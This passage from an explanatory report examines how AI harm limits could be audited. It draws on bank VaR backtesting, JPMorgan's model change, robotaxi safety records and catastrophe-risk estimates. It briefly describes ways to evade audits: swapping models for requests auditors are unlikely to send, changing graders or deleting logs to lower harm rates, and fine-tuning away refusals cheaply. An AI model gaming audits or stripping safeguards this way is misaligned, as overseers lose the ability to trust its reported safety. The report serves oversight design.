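| 1 percent (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2 percent | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3 percent | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4 percent | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5 percent | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The committee made the penalty grow with the number of exceptions because no single cut-off would work well. If regulators rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject about one accurate model in nine. If they rejected only models with ten or more, they would accept 97 percent of models with twice the permitted rate of exceptions.

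The penalty is extra capital. Regulators set the capital requirement by multiplying the model's average risk figure by 1.5 if the bank is in the green zone, by 1.7 after five exceptions, and by 2 after ten. The committee chose these steps to correct for the model's error as well as to penalize the bank. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's VaR covers only 98 percent of days. If losses follow a normal curve, raising VaR by about 13 percent would restore 99 percent coverage, and 1.7 is about 13 percent more than 1.5. In the red zone, regulators may also forbid the bank from using the model.

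### Why the bank test works, and what it leaves out

The bank knows its loss within a day, and comparing a loss of $51 million with a VaR of $50 million takes no judgment. Each day also adds evidence, so a bank that passes by luck this year has to pass again next year. Because the penalty depends on the number of days when losses exceeded VaR, the regulator can act without first proving that the model is flawed.

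But a green result is weak evidence that exceptions occur on no more than 1 percent of days. With four exceptions in 250 days, the true rate could be as high as about 3.6 percent at 95 percent confidence. By the rule of three, even a year with no exceptions would only rule out rates above about 1.2 percent. Regulators treat a model as accurate until the results indicate otherwise, which is closer to guarded rejection than to guarded acceptance. That approach is easier to defend when they repeat the test constantly and a bank must hold a capital cushion even if it passes.

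The test also doesn't measure the size of losses. A bank that exceeds its $50 million VaR by $1 million on three days gets the same result as one that exceeds it by $1 billion on the same number of days. Partly for this reason, the committee now bases capital on expected shortfall, which is the average of the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes. According to the capital chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, banks calculate it over at least ten days and for a period of market stress. The daily backtest still uses 99 percent VaR, because a bank's positions change too much over longer periods for a fair comparison. The backtest is therefore useful only if a model that estimates VaR accurately also tends to estimate expected shortfall accurately.

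Exceptions also tend to come in clusters. When markets fell in March 2020, many banks had several within weeks. The European Central Bank let banks offset the higher multiplier with a cut in another one, because it did not want capital requirements to rise during a crisis. That may have been sensible, but it shows that regulators can override a penalty that is meant to be automatic.

The committee's current rules formally took effect in January 2023, but countries are adopting them at different speeds. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), Canada and Japan have adopted them, the EU will apply them from January 2027, and the UK expects to apply the part on internal models from 2028. US regulators published a new proposal in March 2026. The Federal Reserve will vote on final capital rules on 10 December,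 according to Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026).

A second test compares the daily profits and losses from a trading desk's risk model with those from the bank's own pricing systems, to reveal risks that the model leaves out. Under the Basel rules, a desk that does badly enough loses the right to use its model. The European Commission has suspended this penalty until the end of 2029 and made the test a monitoring tool, because several desks failed for reasons that may have had little to do with the quality of their models. Regulators can attach an automatic penalty to a test only if they trust it not to fail too many good models.

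### How JPMorgan halved its measured risk

A bank can change its VaR by changing the model, even if its investments stay the same. In January 2012, traders in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office were making large bets on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reports that the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Senior managers raised the bank's limit to $140 million for the rest of the month, while the office pressed for quick approval of a new model. The new model cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million on the first day.

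The old model seemed too cautious, so there was a reasonable case for replacing it. It was an internal model at the 95 percent level, so losses should have exceeded VaR on 12 or 13 days a year. The new model's developer told investigators that losses had not exceeded VaR once in the previous year. If the old model had been accurate and the days independent, the chance of no exceptions would have been about three in a million. The Basel penalties apply only when a bank has too many exceptions, so they would not have revealed that a model was too cautious.

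But the bank had little evidence that the new model was better. It normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but this time it did only limited backtesting. The developer, who had never designed a VaR model before, worked with the traders whose risk the model measured and entered data into spreadsheets by hand. The bank later found a calculation error that had probably halved the model's estimate of volatility.

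Managers also left the office's limit at $95 million, although someone had recommended lowering it to $70 million to match the new model. The portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later, and the office never exceeded its limit again. On 6 April, the office's VaR was $68 million under the new model and would have been $192 million under the old one. The trades lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

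Another of the bank's models, which estimated extreme losses over a year, gave a better warning. In early March, its estimate was $6.3 billion for the portfolio as it stood in late February. The office's chief market risk officer wrote to a trading manager that the numbers "look like garbage". The estimate's close match with the eventual loss is partly a coincidence, but the traders would have lost much less if they had stopped buying then.

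The Basel backtest would probably not have caught the problem with JPMorgan's new model in time. Banks did not need regulators' approval for models they used only to manage risk internally, and JPMorgan dropped this model in May, after about 70 trading days. The daily results were also unreliable because the traders hid losses by misstating the value of their positions. The bank's main regulator had received copies of emails about the model but asked no questions at the time.

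An AI developer could produce a similar fall in its reported harm rate by changing the grader. If a new grader flags half as many answers as the old one, the reported rate halves even though the chatbot is the same. An auditor could guard against this by requiring the developer to run both graders on the same answers for a few months and to have people review the cases where the graders disagree.

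### One year in 200

European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Regulators can't verify that standard by counting outcomes. They would need 598 years without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that an insurer's yearly chance of exhausting its capital is below one in 200. Six hundred similar insurers would provide about as many insurer-years in a single year, but their failures would not be independent, since a financial crisis or a severe storm could hit many of them at once. A year without failures may mean only that no such event occurred.

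Banks must meet an even stricter standard for the risk that issuers default on bonds the banks trade. The model must estimate a loss that the bank would exceed in only one year in 1,000. The Basel Committee accepts that backtesting can't validate this estimate properly. It tells banks to rely more on indirect methods, such as testing how much the estimate depends on each assumption, and to consider events worse than any in the historical record. An auditor can therefore check the process, but not whether the true chance of exceeding the estimated loss in a year is one in 1,000 or one in 300.

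### A fatality rate for automated vehicles

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (Regulation 2022/1426) suggests a limit of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), based on current accident data for cars, buses and trucks. The limit is indicative, and a manufacturer may use other measures if it can show that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

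Verifying the limit from experience alone would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would need almost three and a half years. Regulators have to approve or reject a vehicle long before that, so they rely mostly on simulations, track tests and the manufacturer's analysis.

The UN rules on automated driving drawn up in 2026 rely on a safety case instead of a fixed fatality rate. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Authorities also audit how the manufacturer manages safety and test the vehicle on tracks and public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report serious occurrences, so authorities can compare the safety case with what happens on the road.

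*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, contains the best-known calculation of how much driving it would take to prove safety. They started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. The arithmetic still holds, but companies now have far more than 100 cars, and most of their miles come from carrying passengers.

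Injuries are much more common than deaths. Human drivers caused about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury to pass the equivalent test. No large fleet will drive that far without any injuries, but injuries are frequent enough to compare a fleet's rate with the rate for human drivers.

### Waymo's record and the human baseline

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published the most detailed record. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January 2025 with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 79 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 85 percent fewer with a suspected serious injury. The second figure is much less certain (95 percent interval 39 to 99 percent) because it is based on very few crashes. By September 2025 the total had reached 127 million miles,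 and Waymo reported reductions of about 80 and 90 percent.

Those 127 million miles, which included at least two fatal crashes, were too few to show a lower death rate. In one crash, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the rider. If both crashes count, the 95 percent upper confidence bound is about five fatal crashes per 100 million miles. If only crashes that a Waymo caused count, which excludes both, the bound is about 2.4. Both bounds are above the human death rate.

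Fewer injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion. Fatal crashes involve high speeds more often than other crashes do. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public only in November 2025, so its earlier record provides little evidence about freeways.

The result also depends on how human drivers' crashes are counted. US regulators have estimated that nearly a third of injury crashes are never reported to police, whereas robotaxi companies must report even minor ones. Suppose an automated fleet has one injury crash per million miles and police records show three for human drivers. The fleet's rate is 67 percent lower, but correcting for unreported crashes raises the human rate to 4.4 and the difference to 77 percent. An auditor would want to see both figures because the correction is an estimate.

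An average includes drunk and reckless drivers, and about 30 percent of US road deaths involve drunk driving. The UN rules and British law instead refer to a competent and careful driver. That standard is higher and arguably fairer, but nobody keeps accident statistics for such drivers. The EU's figure is easier to check because it is based on the average.

Much of the evidence comes from the companies. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required them to report crashes involving automated driving, but calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, which the companies record themselves. Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculations. Insurance claims provide another check. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.

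Companies can still leave the most important facts out of required reports. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Waymo's competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another driver knocked her into its path. Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first reports to the federal regulator. California suspended the company's permits that month, and Cruise later paid penalties for its incomplete reports.

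Outsiders sometimes notice failures that crash statistics miss. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported at least 19 cases in which Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo then recalled its software to fix the problem. A car can pass a stopped bus without crashing, so these violations might not have affected the company's injury rate until a car hit a child.

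### Which parts would work for AI

A regulator could use the Basel zones for an output threshold with few changes. Suppose the limit is one harmful answer in 100,000 and an auditor grades 300,000 random answers every quarter. A system exactly at the limit would give three harmful answers per quarter on average. The Basel method would set the green zone at 0 to 5 harmful answers, amber at 6 to 10, and red at 11 or more. A system with twice the permitted harm rate would have a 45 percent chance of a green result in one quarter, but only a 4 percent chance of green results in four quarters in a row.

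A system exactly at the limit would have about a 30 percent chance of leaving the green zone at least once in a year, so the first penalty should be mild and, as in banking, help correct the problem. The developer might have to tighten its filters or pay for a larger sample next quarter. The regulator could reserve a ban on serving new users for the red zone. Missing records should count as harmful answers, because otherwise a developer could improve its score by deleting logs.

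Staged release would work too. California has separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and carrying the public, so a company has to build up a record before it can expand. An AI developer could start with 1 percent of its users. On a service that gives a billion answers a day, that would produce ten million answers a day, more than enough to check a limit of one in 100,000. Most of the time would go to grading the answers and waiting for harms that take weeks to appear.

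Compulsory reporting is harder to apply to AI. A serious crash leaves a damaged car, and usually witnesses and a police report. Someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice may never connect the illness with the advice. Laws on AI have begun to require reports of serious incidents, but a company can report only the harms it learns about. If users report one harmful answer in 50, ten reports mean about 500 harmful answers. If the company then makes its report button harder to find, the number of reports may fall to five even though the answers are no safer. Automatic penalties based on such reports would give companies a reason to avoid learning about harms. A regulator would do better to base penalties on random samples of answers, which the auditor can draw whether or not anyone complains.

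Sampling answers doesn't help when the harm can't be seen in them. Code written by an AI system may contain a security flaw that nobody exploits until two years later, by which time the AI developer has replaced the model several times. By contrast, a bank's losses appear in its accounts the next day, so regulators can raise its capital requirement while it still holds the same kinds of positions.

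Harm is also easier to attribute to a vehicle than to a chatbot. Investigators can usually reconstruct a crash from sensor data, and if they can't agree who caused it, regulators can count every crash in which the vehicle was involved. A widely used chatbot will be involved in many harms by coincidence. If 100 million people used a chatbot every week, about 9,000 of them would die by suicide each year at the global average rate, and nearly all of them would have used it shortly before they died, even if it had no effect on anyone. An auditor could grade the answers they received, but could not tell from the number of deaths how many the chatbot had caused or prevented.

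## Can a limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe be audited?

An auditor can check much of the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate of catastrophe risk, but cannot confirm the final probability. A rough estimate can still show that a risk is probably far above a limit. Showing that it is below a very strict limit is much harder, because the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more and could omit causes of catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

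### Proposed limits

Few people have proposed a numerical limit. The best-known proposal comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. A podcast summary by Shortform gives his limit as one in 100 million per year. If we count only people alive today, his two figures amount to about 80 and 8 expected deaths a year.

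Extinction is far worse than a meltdown, so a stricter limit makes sense. But Russell's starting point is 1,000 times stricter than the US goal of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Starting from that goal, the same reasoning would give a limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million. The limit also needs to specify what it applies to. If it applied to each developer separately, ten developers that all met it could together create ten times the risk permitted for one.

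Russell concludes that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. The same article reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 25 and 10 percent respectively. Neither figure has a time period, so they can't be compared directly with a yearly limit. A 10 percent chance spread evenly over 75 years is about 0.14 percent a year, or 140,000 times Russell's looser limit. An executive's guess is poor evidence, but the risk would still exceed the limit if this one were 1,000 times too high.

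*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes instead that AI models with access to a developer's code, training runs and research notes forecast the probability of specific disasters. If the forecast exceeded a limit, regulators would pause development until it fell back below that limit. One example is a biological incident that kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 2029, with access to a particular OpenAI model as a necessary or substantial cause. This definition specifies the severity, period, territory and causation, which most proposals leave vague.

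Abaluck leaves setting a limit for later work, but considers a 10 percent chance of extinction within a year clearly unacceptable. That is ten million times Russell's looser figure, and many limits between the two could be reasonable. In an interview with NDTV, Russell also urged governments to set acceptable levels for each type of consequence.

### How analysts build an estimate

Analysts estimate AI risks much as nuclear engineers estimate core damage, but they take the probability of each step from test results, records of past incidents or experts' estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out one version of this method. Assessors consider a system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its access to tools and other resources, and the parts of society it could harm. They take one of these at a time, imagine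 it at the highest plausible level with the rest unchanged, and ask what new harms become possible. They then trace the steps from the system to the harm and record their evidence and assumptions.

Because there is little data on AI accidents, Wisakanto and colleagues use broad probability bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. These bands reflect the uncertainty, but they can leave compliance undecided. If assessors put a scenario's probability between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year, and the limit is one in 2,000, the actual probability could be above or below the limit.

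*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows how test results can enter the calculation. It estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, using historical cases, expert elicitation and the frequency of comparable events. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply that an average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people. Researchers could test the assumption about graduates' abilities in a trial with a harmless virus, but no trial could measure how many graduates would want to start an epidemic.

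### A model of ransomware attacks

The non-profit SaferAI has published some of the most detailed models of AI risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cover nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. One model concerns criminals who steal a small company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. Without AI, the estimated yearly damage is:

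10 criminal groups × 200 attempts per group × 6.4 percent success × $0.8 million per success = about $102 million

The 6.4 percent is itself a product of probabilities, one for each step the attackers must complete, such as entering the network, gaining administrator rights and copying the data. The team estimated these probabilities from industry reports and its own judgement. For example, it gave attackers who reached those steps a 90 percent chance of collecting the data and an 80 percent chance of completing the final encryption.

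To estimate the effect of AI, the team asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI system that could solve certain hacking tasks. Each expert made 50 estimates, each with a range and a confidence level, then discussed them with the others and revised them. This was too slow to repeat for all nine models, so the team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts.

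A computer then drew 100,000 random combinations of values from the simulated experts' answers. With the best AI available in October 2025, the estimated yearly damage ranged from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion (5th to 95th percentile), a 200-fold range. The human experts expected much larger increases from AI than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

Across the nine models, AI increased the expected damage in seven and reduced it in two. The reductions were partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which left out some of the most expensive outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

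Expected damage also differs from the probability of a catastrophe. An expected loss of $100 million a year could come from 125 attacks a year that cost $0.8 million each, or from one $100 billion attack every 1,000 years. Only the second would matter for a catastrophe threshold. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find such extreme events hard to estimate by intuition, and suggest modelling them separately.

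### How errors multiply

Suppose an analyst multiplies five factors, each of which could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out. They combine on a logarithmic scale as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12. If all five errors are in the same direction, the product could be off by a factor of 3⁵, or 243.

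| Relation between the errors | Uncertainty of the product | Range for an estimate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Factor of 12 | One in 12 million to one in 86,000 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | Factor of 70 | One in 70 million to one in 14,000 |
| All lean the same way | Factor of 243 | One in 243 million to one in 4,100 |

The errors are unlikely to be fully independent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. An analyst who underestimates AI at one step will probably underestimate it at others. Most current risk models assume independence, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Modelling the correlations is possible but difficult, because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with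 five factors to 45 with ten.

Errors can also be biased in one direction because someone wants a low result. A company that uses a third of the best estimate for each of five factors will report a risk 243 times too low, and may be able to defend each choice individually.

Combining the ranges in the ransomware model also produces a wide range of results. Even without AI, Murray and colleagues estimate 1 to 40 criminal groups, 75 to 500 attempts per group, and roughly $0.35 million to $1.9 million in damage per successful attack. With the success rate fixed at 6.4 percent, multiplying the low ends gives $1.7 million in damage a year, and multiplying the high ends gives $2.4 billion. Each draw in the team's simulation takes all its values from the same expert, so an expert's general pessimism affects every value in the draw. But this does not capture mistakes that all the experts share.

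### How well experts forecast AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

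Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Suppose a regulator had set a limit of 1 percent a year and accepted the experts' 0.3 percent as evidence of compliance. By the experts' reasoning, the risk would have exceeded the limit almost immediately, unless better safeguards had reduced it.

The experts' error about the speed of AI progress does not show that the 1.5 percent figure is wrong, and it would take a very long time to test that figure by experience. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97 percent if the yearly risk is 0.3 percent, and 86 percent if it is 1.5 percent. A decade without an epidemic is thus only 1.13 times as likely under the lower figure as under the higher one.

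Forecasts of extinction differ much more. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which the same institute gathered 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 percent. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' larger error is a reason to trust them somewhat less about AI, but it doesn't show which group's extinction forecast is closer to the truth.

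The choice of experts can determine whether a company passes. In a 2023 survey cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The mean was 16.2 percent because some gave much higher figures. People who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50 percent when asked a similar question.

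Readers can also mistake a precise average for a precise estimate of risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. On average, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no one added new safeguards, with a 95 percent interval from 16.9 to 26.4 percent. The interval shows how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, so its upper end is not an upper confidence bound on the risk. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies.

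This survey's definition of catastrophe also covered very different events, including more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A single hurricane can cause losses that large. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be at least 85 percent, but the categories overlap, so the combined chance could be much lower.

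AI models cost less to consult than experts, and their estimates agree more closely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 models and found a mean estimate of 10.2 percent, with 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate, because the models learned from much of the same text. The typical estimate also rose with the model's price, from 7.0 percent for the cheapest models to 13.2 percent for the most expensive, so a developer could nearly halve its reported risk by consulting the cheapest models instead of the most expensive. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI models to judge the danger of similar models is partly circular.

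### Attackers who adapt and disasters without precedent

An attacker, unlike a failing pump, looks for the route most likely to work. Suppose there are two ways to get dangerous instructions from an AI system, which work 5 percent and 4 percent of the time. A new filter cuts the first to 0.5 percent. A risk model that includes only the first route would show a 90 percent fall in the attacker's chance of success. But the attacker can switch to the second route, so the true fall is only 20 percent.

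Most risk models describe one likely attack against a fixed defence. SaferAI's models leave out new defences, which may make the estimates too high, and other routes of attack, which may make them too low. Analysts could add both, but would then have to estimate many more numbers. Jackson and colleagues suggest updating simple models often instead, although they doubt that the field has enough resources to keep up.

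An AI system could also find new routes to harm on its own. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing modern AI to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Even a careful list of known failures would be incomplete for such a system.

Disasters that have never happened are even harder to estimate, because there may be no baseline to multiply. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. If no amateur has ever tried, the baseline is zero, and so is any multiple of it. The analyst has to choose an absolute number of attacks with almost no evidence. For cyberattacks, analysts can at least use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the steps attackers take. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for loss of control or biological weapons.

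The short history of AI tells us little about the probability of a catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession, which Littlewood and Strigini applied to past software projects, would give a one-in-six chance of a catastrophe next year after four years of widely used chatbots without one. Few people would believe that figure, but we can't rule it out from the record alone.

### What an auditor can check

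| Part of the estimate | What an auditor can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Look for missing routes to harm | Whether the list is complete |
| Sources | Trace each figure and look for conflicting ones | How many events nobody recorded |
| Expert elicitation | Check who took part and how they answered | Whether the experts are right |
| Sensitivity | Repeat the calculation with other plausible values | Whether the true values are in the range |
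| Calibration | Compare forecasts of nearer events with results | Whether the same skill applies to catastrophes |

Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound above the limit is therefore enough to fail a system, but one below the limit isn't enough to pass it, because the missing scenarios could bring the total risk over it.

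Checking sources can change an estimate substantially. To estimate the number of ransomware groups, Murray and colleagues needed the share of attackers who both steal and encrypt data. The figures in their sources ranged from about 30 to 96 percent, and they used 40 percent because it was the easiest to apply. Using 90 percent would have more than doubled both the number of groups and the estimated damage. An outsider can notice this because the team published its reasoning.

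The experts' individual answers are also worth checking. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of the baseline figure for a world without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate regardless of how capable the AI was.

The experts also varied widely in whether they gave broader ranges when they disagreed with the group. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) suggests giving more weight to experts who are more confident. Given these results, that weighting could favor overconfident experts the most, so an auditor should also ask for the estimate with equal weights.

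An auditor can test some assumptions directly. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing parts of a risk model with randomised trials, such as those measuring how much AI helps novice hackers. Abaluck also proposes asking forecasters to predict more frequent events, such as security incidents and the test scores of unreleased models. If a forecaster gives 100 such events a 10 percent chance each, about ten should happen. But testing forecasts of one in a million would take about three million forecasts without a single event. Good forecasts of common events are therefore a reason to trust a forecaster, but they cannot confirm the forecaster's estimate of a tiny probability.

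### Is a rough estimate worth having?

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts see where they disagree, which is hard when everyone writes "low" or "moderate". Comparisons between options can also be more reliable than the individual estimates. In the epidemic survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The figure fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The baseline was 0.3 percent, so these measures removed about 90 percent of the increase. That share would be the same if all three figures were five times too high.

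The main objection is that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* warns against regulators asking for "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". Jackson and colleagues found that experts doubted more detailed models would help, because a model with many steps can look accurate even when its assumptions are poorly supported. A strict limit also gives whoever estimates the risk a reason to choose favourable assumptions.

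Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different uses of an estimate. Suppose the limit is one in 100 million a year and the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 243 in either direction. An estimate above about one in 410,000 would show that the risk exceeds the limit. To show compliance, the estimate would have to be below one in 24 billion, and the auditor would also have to be confident that it left out no important scenario. A regulator could therefore reasonably use a high estimate to delay a release or require more safeguards, but should not accept a low one as proof that a system is safe.

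## What access would an auditor need, and what do auditors get?

To check a limit on common harmful outputs, an auditor needs little more than an account that allows many queries and a guarantee about which version of the model is being tested. To assess an estimate of catastrophe risk, the auditor needs close to the access an employee has. EU regulators can demand some of this access by law, but private auditors mostly get what the developer agrees to give them. In 2026, private auditors' access ranged from a copy of one report to desks inside the company.

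### Matching access to claims

| Claim | Evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Common harmful outputs are below a limit on a stated mix of requests | A large random test with questions the developer has not seen | High-volume queries to the exact version that users get |
| Harmful outputs are below a limit in real use | A random sample of real conversations, graded by independent judges | Traffic logs, under privacy protection |
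| A very rare output is below a limit | Extrapolation or importance sampling | Output probabilities, activations or weights |
| The chance of a catastrophe is below a limit | Tests of the model's full abilities, a risk model, and a record of incidents and near misses | Versions without safeguards, reasoning text, incident records, training information and staff interviews |

The case against query-only audits goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues. They argue that an auditor who can only send requests and read answers learns how the model behaved on those requests, but has few ways to find requests that would make it fail. An auditor with the model's weights can calculate which changes to a request make a harmful answer more likely, which is much faster than guessing. They also want auditors to see how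 the developer built the model, including its training data and internal test results.

Access to the weights also lets an auditor train the model a little further to find out whether it has dangerous knowledge that it normally refuses to share. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. A low rate of harmful answers can therefore show that a model rarely shares dangerous knowledge, but not that it has none.

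This argument is strong for rare outputs and catastrophes but much weaker for common outputs, because an auditor can use a large enough random sample to determine whether the harm rate on a defined mix of requests is below a limit. Access to the weights would add little.

Brundage and colleagues link access to their four assurance levels. The first describes the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI in general. The second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the whole organisation. Several of these researchers work for groups that evaluate AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing but also first-hand experience of what auditors lack.

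### Is the tested model the one that users get?

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and released a different one, which came 32nd. An audit could also mislead the public if the tested model differs from the released one, even if the only reason is that the company updated the model after the test.

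One way to check that a company is running the model the auditor tested is to compare cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor records the hash of the weights it tested, and the company's servers must load a file with the same hash. Someone still has to verify what the servers load. Some AI chips can sign a statement about the software and weights they are running, using a key built in by the chip maker. The auditor then has to trust the chip maker instead of the developer, and the check covers only the servers that provide such statements.

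An auditor can also compare the two versions from outside by sending the same prompts to the audited copy and, through ordinary accounts, to the public service. If one answers "yes" to a question 70 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, about 360 answers from each give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used many prompts at once to compare 31 commercial Llama services with the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 gave detectably different answers. Some differences may have innocent causes, such as compressing a model to save money. But a company that wanted to cheat could pass this test by switching models only for requests that the auditor is unlikely to send.

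An auditor with access to the developer's logs can run a stronger check. The auditor picks random requests from real users, runs them again on the audited copy with the same random seed, and compares the answers with the logged ones. If the developer had used a different model for 1 percent of requests, 299 checks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those requests. Rounding differences between chips can change an answer slightly, so the auditor has to allow for small mismatches. The method fails if the developer can leave requests out of the logs.

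Checking the weights would not reveal a change to the product's instructions, tools or filters, and some services choose between several models for each request. The fingerprint that deVadoss proposes avoids both problems by covering the whole configuration.

### Protecting secrets and private conversations

A developer can let an auditor examine its most sensitive material without handing over copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to only a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that AI systems could summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share, although the auditor would then need a reason to trust the summaries.

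Another option is to run the auditor's code on the developer's servers. To estimate a harm rate by importance sampling, the code could use the weights there and return only the estimate and its margin of error. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't read, could hide the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer. The developer could also use zero-knowledge proofs to show mathematically that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. Generating these proofs is still far slower than running the model.

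Real conversations need different protection because they contain medical, legal and personal details. An auditor could run its graders on the developer's servers, have people read only the flagged answers with names removed, and take away only the totals. It could also use differential privacy, which adds random noise to the totals to make it hard to tell whether they include a particular conversation. A common setting adds a typical error of about 1.4 to each count. In a sample of 300,000 answers, a limit of one in 100,000 permits only about three harmful answers, so the noise could change the result. In a sample of three million, the same limit permits about 30, and the noise matters much less.

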